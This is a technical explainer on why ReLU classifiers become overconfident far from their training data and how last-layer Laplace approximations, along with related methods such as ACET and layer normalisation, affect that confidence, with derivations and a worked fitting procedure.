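# Last-layer Laplace approximations and the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data

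## Background: ReLU classifiers, confidence and Laplace approximations

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a probability for each of several classes. Many classifiers use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. These networks can give a class a probability close to one even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. A last-layer Laplace approximation is a correction that practitioners can add after training with little computation. It replaces the single set of values for the last layer's weights with a bell-shaped distribution over possible values, and averages the predictions over that distribution.

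Overconfidence matters wherever an uncertain prediction would trigger a safeguard. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give the examples of a car that could fall back on redundant sensors and a hospital that could ask a doctor to check a diagnosis. Neither happens if the classifier reports 99.9 percent confidence on an input unlike its training data, such as a scan of the wrong organ. Hein and colleagues regard low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier.

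### From ReLU units to class probabilities

A ReLU network computes its output in layers. Write $g^{(0)}(x)=x$ for the input, a list of numbers. Layer $k$ multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights $W^{(k)}$, adds a vector of offsets $b^{(k)}$, and sets every negative entry of the result to zero:

$$g^{(k)}(x)=\max\{0,\;W^{(k)}g^{(k-1)}(x)+b^{(k)}\}.$$

The last layer multiplies and adds in the same way but leaves out the maximum.

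Since $\max(0,t)$ consists of two straight pieces, the network is a piecewise linear function of its input. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units can compute $2\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$, which is 0 below zero, $2x$ between 0 and 1, and $x+1$ above 1. These three intervals are its linear regions, the parts of the input space on which the network is a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). With more inputs, the regions are polytopes, bodies with flat faces. At a given point, the sign of each hidden unit's input determines a half-space, and the region around the point is the intersection of these half-spaces. There are finitely many regions, so some of them stretch to infinity. Hein and colleagues note that the same description covers convolutional and residual layers as well as average and max pooling, and therefore most standard ReLU image classifiers.

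The features $\phi(x)$ are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. In a two-class problem, the last layer combines them into one number, the logit $f(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$, where $w$ holds the last layer's weights and can include a bias if one feature always equals one. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into the probability of one of the classes. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of 10 gives about 0.99995. With more than two classes, the last layer produces a logit $f_j(x)$ for each class $j$, and the softmax function gives class $i$ the probability $e^{f_i(x)}/\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$.

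Confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to the most probable class. With two classes, it equals $\sigma(|f(x)|)$ and lies between one half and one. With $K$ classes, its lowest possible value is $1/K$. In the toy network above, an input of 100 has a logit of 101, so the confidence is within $10^{-43}$ of one, even if every training input was between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches one as the input moves farther away in almost any direction.

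### Calibration, MMC and AUROC

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) caution that the result depends on the choice of bins, and point out that newer networks are often better calibrated without any correction than the older ones that prompted the discussion of calibration. A classifier that is well calibrated on familiar data can still make confident errors on unfamiliar data.

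Measuring calibration also requires labels. An image of random noise has no correct answer among the ten digits, so its confidence can't be compared with accuracy. For out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, researchers tend to use measures that need no class labels. Mean maximum confidence, or MMC, is the average confidence over a dataset. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports both measures as percentages.

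A model can do well on AUROC and badly on MMC, or the reverse. A classifier with confidence 0.99 on every familiar image and 0.98 on every unfamiliar one has a perfect AUROC, yet its MMC on the unfamiliar images is 0.98. A two-class model that returns one half for everything has an ideal MMC on unfamiliar data but is useless. Neither metric measures calibration, though the literature sometimes blurs the distinction. A method that lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs does not necessarily produce probabilities that match frequencies.

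### Prior, posterior and the Gaussian around the MAP estimate

Ordinary training finds one setting of the weights $\theta$, although many others would fit the data $D$ about as well. Bayesian inference accounts for these other settings by using a distribution over the weights. It combines a prior $p(\theta)$, the distribution before any data are observed, with a likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$, the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the observed labels. By Bayes' rule, the posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$ is the product of the two, rescaled to integrate to one.

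Kristiadi (2022) explains in *Low-Cost Bayesian Methods for Fixing Neural Networks’ Overconfidence* that standard training already contains most of these ingredients. The cross-entropy loss that classifiers minimise is the negative log-likelihood. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, is the negative logarithm of a zero-mean Gaussian prior, up to a constant. If each weight has prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, the penalty is $\|\theta\|^2/(2\sigma_0^2)$, so strong weight decay corresponds to a small prior variance. Minimising the loss and the penalty together finds the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

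A prediction from the MAP estimate uses the location of the peak and ignores its width. The Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior instead:

$$p(y=1\mid x,D)=\int \sigma(f_\theta(x))\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

The average stays close to the MAP prediction when plausible weights give similar predictions for an input, and moves towards one half when some give large positive logits and others large negative ones. This average is hard to compute because neither its integral nor the rescaling constant in Bayes' rule has a usable exact form for a neural network.

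The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. Let $L(\theta)$ be the negative log posterior. At its minimum the slope is zero, so to second order

$$L(\theta)\approx L(\theta_{\text{MAP}})+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})^\top\Lambda\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}}),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the Hessian of $L$ at the MAP estimate, the matrix of its second derivatives. The exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian, here with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$. The Hessian splits into a part from the data and a part from the prior. Writing $H$ for the Hessian of the negative log likelihood, and noting that the penalty $\|\theta\|^2/(2\sigma_0^2)$ has Hessian $I/\sigma_0^2$, with $I$ the identity matrix, one obtains

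$$\Sigma=\left(H+\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I\right)^{-1}.$$

For a single weight with $H=24$ and a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance is $1/25$, so the standard deviation is 0.2. If the training data do not constrain the weight, $H=0$ and the variance stays at its prior value. Kristiadi and Hennig, in an article for Machine Learning for Science, describe this in terms of the shape of the peak, which is narrow when the weight is well determined and wide when it is poorly determined.

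The Laplace approximation is attractive in practice because training already provides the centre of the Gaussian. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Laplace Redux* that the only extra step is to compute the curvature, so the method works even on a network that somebody else trained. But the approximation uses only the location and curvature at one point, and Kristiadi notes that it can be inaccurate away from the mode.

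### Why the last layer is a special case

That drawback is serious for a whole network. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so every peak of the posterior has many exact copies. These copies are harmless because they all make the same predictions. But Gillis and Trappenberg describe the posterior of a large network as also having many distinct peaks, separated by barriers of high loss, that correspond to different solutions. A Gaussian around one peak leaves out the disagreement among these solutions.

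Flat directions cause a separate problem. In the network $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ with positive inputs and positive $w_1$, the output depends on the weights only through the product $w_1w_2$. If the data require a product close to 1, the settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼) fit equally well, as does every other point on the curve $w_1w_2=1$. At the best-fitting points the likelihood has no curvature along that curve, so $H$ is singular and has no inverse. Adding the prior term restores an inverse, but a Gaussian still cannot follow the curve. A Gaussian centred at (1, 1) spreads in a straight line towards (2, 0), where the network outputs zero. With a wide prior, a good part of the approximate posterior therefore covers weights that fit the data badly. ReLU networks have a rescaling of this kind at every hidden unit.

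Both difficulties disappear once the features are fixed. The logit $w^\top\phi(x)$ is linear in $w$, and what remains is logistic regression with the features as inputs, or softmax regression when there are more than two classes. In the two-class case

$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training input $x_i$. The curvature in any direction $v$ is $v^\top Hv=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)(v^\top\phi(x_i))^2$, a sum of squares with positive coefficients, and so never negative. The log likelihood is therefore concave. Adding the logarithm of a Gaussian prior makes the log posterior strictly concave, with exactly one peak. Every eigenvalue of $H+I/\sigma_0^2$ is at least $1/\sigma_0^2$, so the inverse exists for any finite prior variance, even with fewer training examples than features. Softmax regression does have flat directions of its own, since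 adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no probability, but there the flat directions are straight and the prior supplies the missing curvature.

Because the logits are linear in the last-layer weights, Gaussian weights give exactly Gaussian logits. Whole-network methods need linearisation for this, which means replacing the network with its first-order expansion in the weights. Daxberger and colleagues add that linearity makes the last layer's Hessian equal to the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which whole-network methods use as a substitute because the true Hessian can have negative curvature. The last-layer covariance is also much smaller. A two-class network with 512 features needs a 512 by 512 matrix, whereas a full covariance over ten million weights would have $10^{14}$ entries.

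A concave log posterior need not be Gaussian. If a hyperplane in feature space separates the two training classes perfectly, the fit keeps improving as the weights are scaled up along the separating direction and worsens as they are scaled down. The posterior is then skewed, which a Gaussian cannot represent because it is symmetric.

More importantly, this regularity is conditional on the features. The Gaussian approximates the posterior of $w$ given the particular $\phi$ that training produced, without averaging over other possibilities for the earlier layers. Training again from a different random start would yield different features and a different last-layer posterior, which would be just as well behaved but might disagree with the first about an unusual input. Gillis and Trappenberg criticize last-layer Laplace both for assuming a posterior with a single peak and for ignoring uncertainty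 in the features. The second criticism is stronger, because the posterior provably has a single peak once the features are fixed.

### Where the method comes from

Laplace's approximation dates from the eighteenth century, and David MacKay brought it to neural networks in two 1992 papers. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, he derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs. In a companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, he argued that a classifier should average its output over the posterior. His simple approximation to that average "moderates" the probabilities of the most probable classifier, and the last-layer method still relies on this idea.

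Researchers later restricted the Bayesian treatment to the last layer, with several attempts between 2008 and 2014. In *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015) trained a network in the ordinary way and then replaced its output layer with Bayesian linear regression on the learned features. They used it for Bayesian optimization, the search for the minimum of a function that takes a lot of time or other resources to evaluate, and needed error bars to decide where to look next. To model which inputs were valid, they used logistic regression with a Laplace approximation over the output weights, which is a last-layer Laplace approximation, though they didn't call it that. They also found that ReLU features could lead to extremely large uncertainty estimates because they are unbounded, so they switched to the bounded tanh function. The large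 estimates caused excessive exploration in their search, but the same growth in uncertainty keeps a classifier's confidence down far from its data.

*A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) made the approximation computationally feasible for all layers by using a Kronecker factorisation, which builds each layer's curvature from two smaller square matrices. The method gave better uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data than dropout or a diagonal Laplace approximation, without retraining the network. Hein and colleagues published their theorem in 2019, and a year later Kristiadi and colleagues proved that for two-class networks a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below one far from the training data. In 2021 Daxberger and colleagues released a software library, laplace, that applies the approximation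 only to the last layer by default.

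## Checking whether a network becomes overconfident far from its data

A practitioner can usually predict from the architecture alone whether a classifier's confidence will approach 100% far from the training data, and can test the prediction by multiplying a few inputs by increasingly large factors. Both checks are based on a theorem that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

### The theorem and its proof

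On each linear region $Q_l$ the logits are an affine function of the input, $f(z)=V^lz+a^l$. The matrix $V^l$ has one row per class, and the vector $a^l$ has one offset per class. Suppose that no $V^l$ contains two identical rows. Then for almost any input $x$ there is a class $k$ for which

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\delta x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\delta x)}}=1.$$

The confidence therefore approaches one as the factor $\delta$ grows. Class $k$ may differ from the class the network predicts at $x$.

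The proof uses the ray from the origin formed by the points $\delta x$ as $\delta$ grows. Linear regions are convex, so a region that contains two points of the ray also contains every point between them. Each region therefore covers at most one interval of the ray. Since finitely many regions cover the whole infinite ray, one of these intervals has no upper end. So beyond some value of $\delta$, the ray stays in a single region $Q_t$.

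Inside that region each logit is a straight line in $\delta$:

$$f_k(\delta x)=\delta\,\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k,$$

where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V^t$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the steepest line. Its lead over any other class $j$ is $\delta\langle v_{k^*}-v_j,x\rangle+a_{k^*}-a_j$, which grows linearly. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{k^*}}$ gives the confidence in terms of these leads:

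$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k^*}e^{-(f_{k^*}(\delta x)-f_j(\delta x))}}.$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to one.

The same formula shows how far is far enough. Let $g$ be the smallest difference in slope between class $k^*$ and another class, and $c$ the smallest difference in offset. Once the ray has entered its final region, the confidence is at least $1-\epsilon$ as soon as

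$$g\delta+c\;\ge\;\log\frac{(K-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}.$$

With ten classes and a target of 99.9%, the right-hand side is about 9.1. The theorem puts no upper limit on the required $\delta$, because $g$ can be arbitrarily close to zero while still positive.

The condition on the rows is needed because, if the two leading classes had identical rows, the difference between their logits would stay the same however far the input moved. In a two-class network with a single logit, the equivalent condition is that the logit's slope is not zero. The network $2\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$ violates this condition for negative $x$, where its logit is always 0 and its confidence therefore stays at one half. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine such a region in a normally trained network unless the output is constant there anyway, and point out that an exception would exempt only the inputs in that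 region. A network with identical rows in all of its unbounded regions would avoid the problem, but they consider how to train one an open question.

We need to say "almost any $x$" because two different rows can still give the same slope along a particular ray, when $x$ is perpendicular to $v_i-v_j$. For each pair of classes in each region, these inputs form a hyperplane through the origin. Finitely many hyperplanes have zero volume, so a randomly drawn input misses all of them with probability one.

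### Why temperature scaling does not help

If a two-class network's logit along some ray is $0.5\delta-1$, its confidence is one half at $\delta=2$, where the logit is 0. The confidence rises to 0.982 at $\delta=10$, where the logit is 4, and to 0.9999 at $\delta=20$, where the logit is 9.

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for miscalibrated confidence. It divides every logit by a constant $T$, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. With $T=2$, the logit in the example becomes $0.25\delta-0.5$, and the confidence reaches 0.9999 at $\delta=38$ instead of 20. With $T=10$, it reaches 0.9999 at $\delta=182$. Temperature scaling multiplies the $\delta$ needed to reach a given high confidence by roughly $T$, but confidence still approaches one as $\delta$ grows. In a two-class problem, it also leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, so it cannot change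 the AUROC.

Hein and colleagues make the same point about a reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Inputs far from the data pass any threshold below one. Hein and colleagues conclude that no processing of the outputs can solve the problem without a change to the architecture.

Averaging the outputs of several networks only partly helps. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that predictions aggregated over several ReLU networks also converge to fixed values along a ray, as do other common measures of uncertainty. Beyond some point, the average therefore barely changes with distance. For example, if each of five networks predicts one class with a probability that tends to one, and four of them predict class A, the averaged confidence in A tends to 0.8. If all five predict A, it tends to one. A last-layer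 Laplace approximation behaves differently because the spread of its logits keeps growing along with their mean.

### Multiplying inputs until the network is certain

Hein and colleagues based an experiment on the theorem. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and residual networks on the colour image sets SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They then drew 10,000 images of uniform random noise and scaled each one up from a factor of one to find the smallest factor at which the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 28.1 on SVHN, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 on CIFAR-100. These factors depend on the slopes that training produces, so the results for these 2019 networks don't carry over to other models.

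The test is easy to repeat on any classifier. Plotting the gap between the top two logits is better than plotting the confidence, because single-precision arithmetic rounds a confidence within about $3\times10^{-8}$ of one to exactly one. If the gap settles into a straight upward line, the ray has probably reached its final region. Several starting inputs are necessary because the slope varies with direction.

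Valid images, however, cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying a noise image by even 1.01 nearly always pushes it out of range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to such a bounded domain, so they also clipped the scaled noise images back into the permitted range. At a factor of 8.1, clipping turns about 88% of the pixel values into ones, which leaves an almost white image with some darker specks. The ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the clipped images for every dataset, so they were overconfident on valid inputs too.

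Other inputs, such as time, do grow without a natural limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to inputs in which only some coordinates grow. The proof treats the contribution of the fixed coordinates, such as a brain scan, as an extra bias in the first layer, which leaves a smaller ReLU network whose entire input grows. The condition on the rows then has to hold for this smaller network. If time is the only growing coordinate, the classes need different slopes in time, so the theorem would not apply to a network whose output stops changing with time far in the future.

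Hoffmann and Klein also trained a ReLU classifier on scans from 2005 to 2008 to predict the stage of the disease from a scan and its date. Its expected calibration error was 0.10 on other scans from that period, 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025. This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for it. The two later test sets contain only 92 and 11 observations, and the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here weights all classes equally, fell from 49% to about 6%. Such a large drop in accuracy raises calibration error even if confidence doesn't change.

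### Training the network to be uncertain about noise

Since Hein and colleagues saw no remedy in processing the outputs, they changed the training. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), adds a penalty for confidence on noise images to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_{\text{CE}}(y_i,f(x_i))+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Big].$$

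Here $Z$ is a random noise image and $p_k(u)$ is the probability of class $k$ at $u$. The outer maximum is over images made by changing each pixel of $Z$ by at most 0.3, and training lowers the confidence at the image where it is highest. Half of the images in each training batch were noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, and then smoothing the result. A simpler variant, called CEDA, penalises confidence only at $Z$ itself.

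On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had a mean maximum confidence of 0.825 on noise images, and both CEDA and ACET reduced it to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But when Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of the noise for confident predictions, the average confidence was 1.000 for the ordinary network, 0.985 for CEDA and 0.112 for ACET. Testing on noise alone would therefore not have shown that CEDA was still overconfident nearby. ACET did not reduce accuracy, with a test error of 8.44% compared with 8.87% for ordinary training.

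ACET helped less on unfamiliar real images that resembled the training data. It lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other objects, confidence stayed at 0.764, and on photographs of classrooms it rose slightly, from 0.738 to 0.745. The MNIST network's confidence fell from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. Noise is therefore a poor substitute for unfamiliar images that are structured like the training data.

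ACET also moved the overconfidence farther from the data without removing it. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to $3.0\times10^{15}$ on MNIST, from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN and from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it remained at 9.9. The theorem predicts that the overconfidence will persist, because a network trained with ACET is still a ReLU network, and finite training can flatten its slopes without making them exactly equal.

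For images, postponing overconfidence may be enough. After clipping, the share of scaled noise images with more than 95% confidence was zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but still 50.2% on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, ACET removed the overconfidence inside the permitted range but left the median scaling factor outside it unchanged, because training on noise controls confidence only in the region that the noise covers.

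### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any classifier whose logits are a piecewise linear function of the input. This includes standard ReLU image classifiers and networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. It also includes networks with batch normalisation, which is a fixed affine map at prediction time because it rescales features by stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics, as it does during training.

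Many newer networks use smooth units such as GELU, which multiplies its input $t$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that the ReLU results do not automatically carry over to these networks. They trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and its output grew linearly in both directions. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other, but this network had some units that grew to the left and others that grew to the right. Of 15 such networks of different sizes, 14 behaved like this. The other had only positive input weights and went flat on the left, like the ReLU example with a logit of 0.

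That experiment concerned regression. In classification, a plain feedforward GELU network without normalisation layers becomes overconfident wherever a ReLU network with the same weights does so because the gap between its largest logit and the others grows without limit. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17, and a bounded error in one layer causes a bounded error in the next, so the two networks' logits stay within a fixed distance of each other. The gap therefore also grows without limit in the GELU network, and its confidence tends to one. Sigmoid and tanh networks behave differently because their units have bounded outputs, which keep the logits bounded too.

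Radial basis function (RBF) networks have the opposite behaviour. Their logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the $N$ training points:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^N c_{ik}\exp(-\gamma r_i^2),$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from $x$ to training point $i$, and $c_{ik}$ is the weight of that point's bump for class $k$. Far from all training points every bump vanishes, all logits tend to zero, and the softmax gives each class a probability of $1/K$. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is sufficient. Let $r$ be the smallest of the distances $r_i$, and let $A=\max_{j,k}\sum_i|c_{ij}-c_{ik}|$ be the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. If

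$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)},$$

then every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$. For example, with ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $A=10$, the confidence is at most 0.11 everywhere beyond a distance of about 2.2. Hein and colleagues called a comparable guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem, and later methods obtained one by adding a model of the data's density.

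### Normalisation layers and transformers

Layer normalisation changes the picture because, unlike batch normalisation, it rescales each input's features by their own size. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\frac{h}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+\frac1d\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

for a vector $h$ of $d$ features, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is never longer than $\sqrt d$. Suppose that an otherwise piecewise linear network applies RMSNorm just before its last layer. Far along a ray, the features before normalisation have the form $\delta u+c$. If $u$ is not zero, the normalised features approach $\sqrt d\,u/\|u\|$, which does not depend on $\delta$. The logits then settle at fixed values, and the confidence levels off below one at a height that depends on the direction of the ray.

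*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the most general result about training. It covers infinitely wide fully connected networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. Without layer normalisation, the network's output, averaged over random initialisations, grows without bound away from the data for some training sets. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, this average stays below a finite bound for every input. The guarantee relies on the training process, because some weight settings that minimise the training loss can give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation.

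Their experiments with finite networks agree. They trained networks on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance in the target, and the network without it explained 31%. On proteins similar in size to the training set, the difference was at most two percentage points. But these were regression tasks, and a classifier with bounded outputs can still be overconfident.

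In transformers, whether normalisation bounds the output depends on where it is applied. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) shows that normalisation inside the transformer's blocks is not enough. Each block adds its result to a running total, so a large input can pass through to the end. A final normalisation layer, with learned scales $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$, applies to the total itself and keeps the length of the vector that the last layer receives below $\|\gamma\|_\infty\sqrt d+\|\beta\|_2$ for every input.

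*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) says that virtually all widely used language models have this final layer. Normalisation places the features on a sphere, and the linear layer then stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse on which all the model's logits lie. The ellipse is specific enough to identify the model, and Finlayson and colleagues confirmed that it does for versions of Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss.

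The theorem therefore does not apply to current transformers. Their logits are bounded, and the networks are not piecewise linear, because attention multiplies functions of the input by one another. A language model's input is also a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot be multiplied by $\delta$.

However, this gives little protection against overconfidence. In a model with 4,096 features, the normalised vector has length 64 if the learned scales equal one and the offsets are zero. If the last-layer weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 64. In a two-class problem, the confidence then stays strictly below one but can come within $2\times10^{-28}$ of it.

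A bounded output can also be inaccurate. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt, with coefficients between −1 and 1. When they drew the coefficients from a range ten times as wide, the mean squared error rose from $9\times10^{-6}$ to 27, while ordinary least squares remained exact. The transformer's predictions had stuck at fixed boundary values. A model trained without the final normalisation did not have this bound, but its error still grew sharply.

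Normalisation also influences confidence on ordinary text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2, an older language model, from which researchers removed layer normalisation through further training. The altered models were overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.034. The paper gives the original model's error as 0.0019 but its interval as 0.018 to 0.020, so the true figure is probably 0.019, in which case the error slightly less than doubled.

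### Unfamiliar inputs that are not far away

The theorem concerns inputs of growing size, but most unfamiliar inputs are of ordinary size and differ from the training data in content. Evidence on these inputs suggests that networks often become less confident. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared predictions on eight datasets with various shifts, including noisy photographs, sketches and product reviews by other writers. The less an input resembled the training data, the closer the prediction tended to be to the best constant guess. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training set, which gives low confidence when the classes are balanced.

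Kang and colleagues trace this to the size of the features. The weights of a trained network respond mainly to a few directions occupied by the training data. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constant bias terms dominate the output. The supporting theory assumes inputs of length at most one, which excludes the rays in Hein and colleagues' theorem. The two results are compatible because an unfamiliar image can produce a weak signal, but multiplying the image by a large enough factor makes that signal strong.

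Networks tend to become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs, though there are exceptions, such as adversarial inputs. Their predictions also often stay well short of the constant guess. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on images of house numbers. Kang and colleagues would expect this drop, but a network that had fully reverted to guessing the class frequencies would have had a mean confidence of 0.1.

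## Fitting a Gaussian to the last layer and predicting with it

Fitting a last-layer Laplace approximation takes one pass over the training data and one matrix inversion, and it doesn't change the network's weights. Each prediction then also requires the variance of the logit. With two classes, a short formula turns the logit's mean and variance into a probability without changing the predicted class. With more classes, the matrices are larger, the formula is less accurate, and the predicted class can change.

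### The procedure for two classes

The starting point is a trained network with last-layer weights $w$ and a prior precision $\tau=1/\sigma_0^2$, which the practitioner has to choose. The algorithm that Kristiadi and colleagues give then comes down to five steps:

1. Switch the network to evaluation mode, run every training input $x_i$ through it once, and record the features $\phi(x_i)$ and the predicted probability $p_i$.
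2. Add up $H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$.
3. Add $\tau$ to every diagonal entry of $H$.
4. Invert the result and store it as $\Sigma$, next to $w$.
5. For a new input $x$, compute the logit's mean $m=w^\top\phi(x)$ and variance $v=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$, and report the probability $\sigma\big(m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)$.

For example, take two features with $w=(1.5,\,0.5)$, $\tau=1$ and a diagonal $H$ with entries 24 and 1, so that the training data constrain the first weight much more than the second. The variances in $\Sigma$ are $1/25$ and $1/2$. An input with features (2, 0) has a logit of 3 with variance 0.16, and its confidence falls only slightly, from 0.953 to 0.948. An input with features (2, 6) has a logit of 6 with variance 18.2, and its confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.891.

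Inverting the matrix is rarely a problem. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that even ResNet-152, a very deep image classifier, has only 2,048 last-layer features, so the matrix has 2,048 rows.

Scaling errors are easy to make because deep learning libraries usually average the loss over examples, whereas $H$ is a sum. A Hessian computed from the averaged loss therefore has to be multiplied by the number of training examples. Without that factor, 50,000 examples count as one, and the Gaussian stays almost as wide as the prior. The published algorithm also estimates the Hessian with a running average over batches, which gives later batches more weight. A plain sum is just as easy to compute and weights all examples equally.

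A correctly computed $H$ can still be small. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at most 0.25 and is nearly zero for examples the network classifies very confidently. If all 50,000 training examples have $p_i=0.9999$, the factors add up to about 5, the same as for 20 examples with $p_i=0.5$. When a network fits its training data this closely, the prior precision largely determines the width of the Gaussian.

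The procedure also assumes that $w$ is at the peak of the posterior, which training reaches only approximately. A Gaussian can still be fitted, but its centre will be slightly off. Since the last layer's log posterior has a single peak once the features are fixed, a practitioner can train that layer alone to convergence before fitting the Gaussian, though this slightly changes the predictions.

### Biases

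Most last layers add a bias $b$ to the logit. The simplest way to include it is to append a constant feature of one, which makes $b$ another weight and adds a row and column to $\Sigma$. Kristiadi and colleagues consider this impractical for networks that somebody else trained, and suggest giving the bias its own independent Gaussian, whose variance is added to $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$.

Independence between $w$ and $b$ is a poor assumption. Suppose the only feature equals 10 for every training input. The data determine the logit $10w+b$ but not $w$ and $b$ separately. With a weak prior, the joint Gaussian gives this logit a variance of about $1/h$, where $h$ is the sum of the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$, while two independent Gaussians give about $2/h$. Appending a one to the features gives the joint Gaussian, and it works for downloaded networks too, because the algorithm uses only the features,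 the probabilities and the stored values of $w$ and $b$.

### Why the curvature is exact

For a network with logits $f_k$ and loss $\ell$ on one example, the chain rule splits the Hessian with respect to the weights into two parts:

$$\nabla^2_w\,\ell=J^\top\big(\nabla^2_f\,\ell\big)J+\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial f_k}\,\nabla^2_w f_k,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix is the first part alone. In the last layer it equals the Hessian, because the logits are linear in $w$ and the second part is zero.

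The remaining part doesn't depend on the labels. For two classes, $\nabla^2_f\,\ell=p(1-p)$ whichever class is correct. Once the network is trained, fitting the Gaussian therefore doesn't require the training labels.

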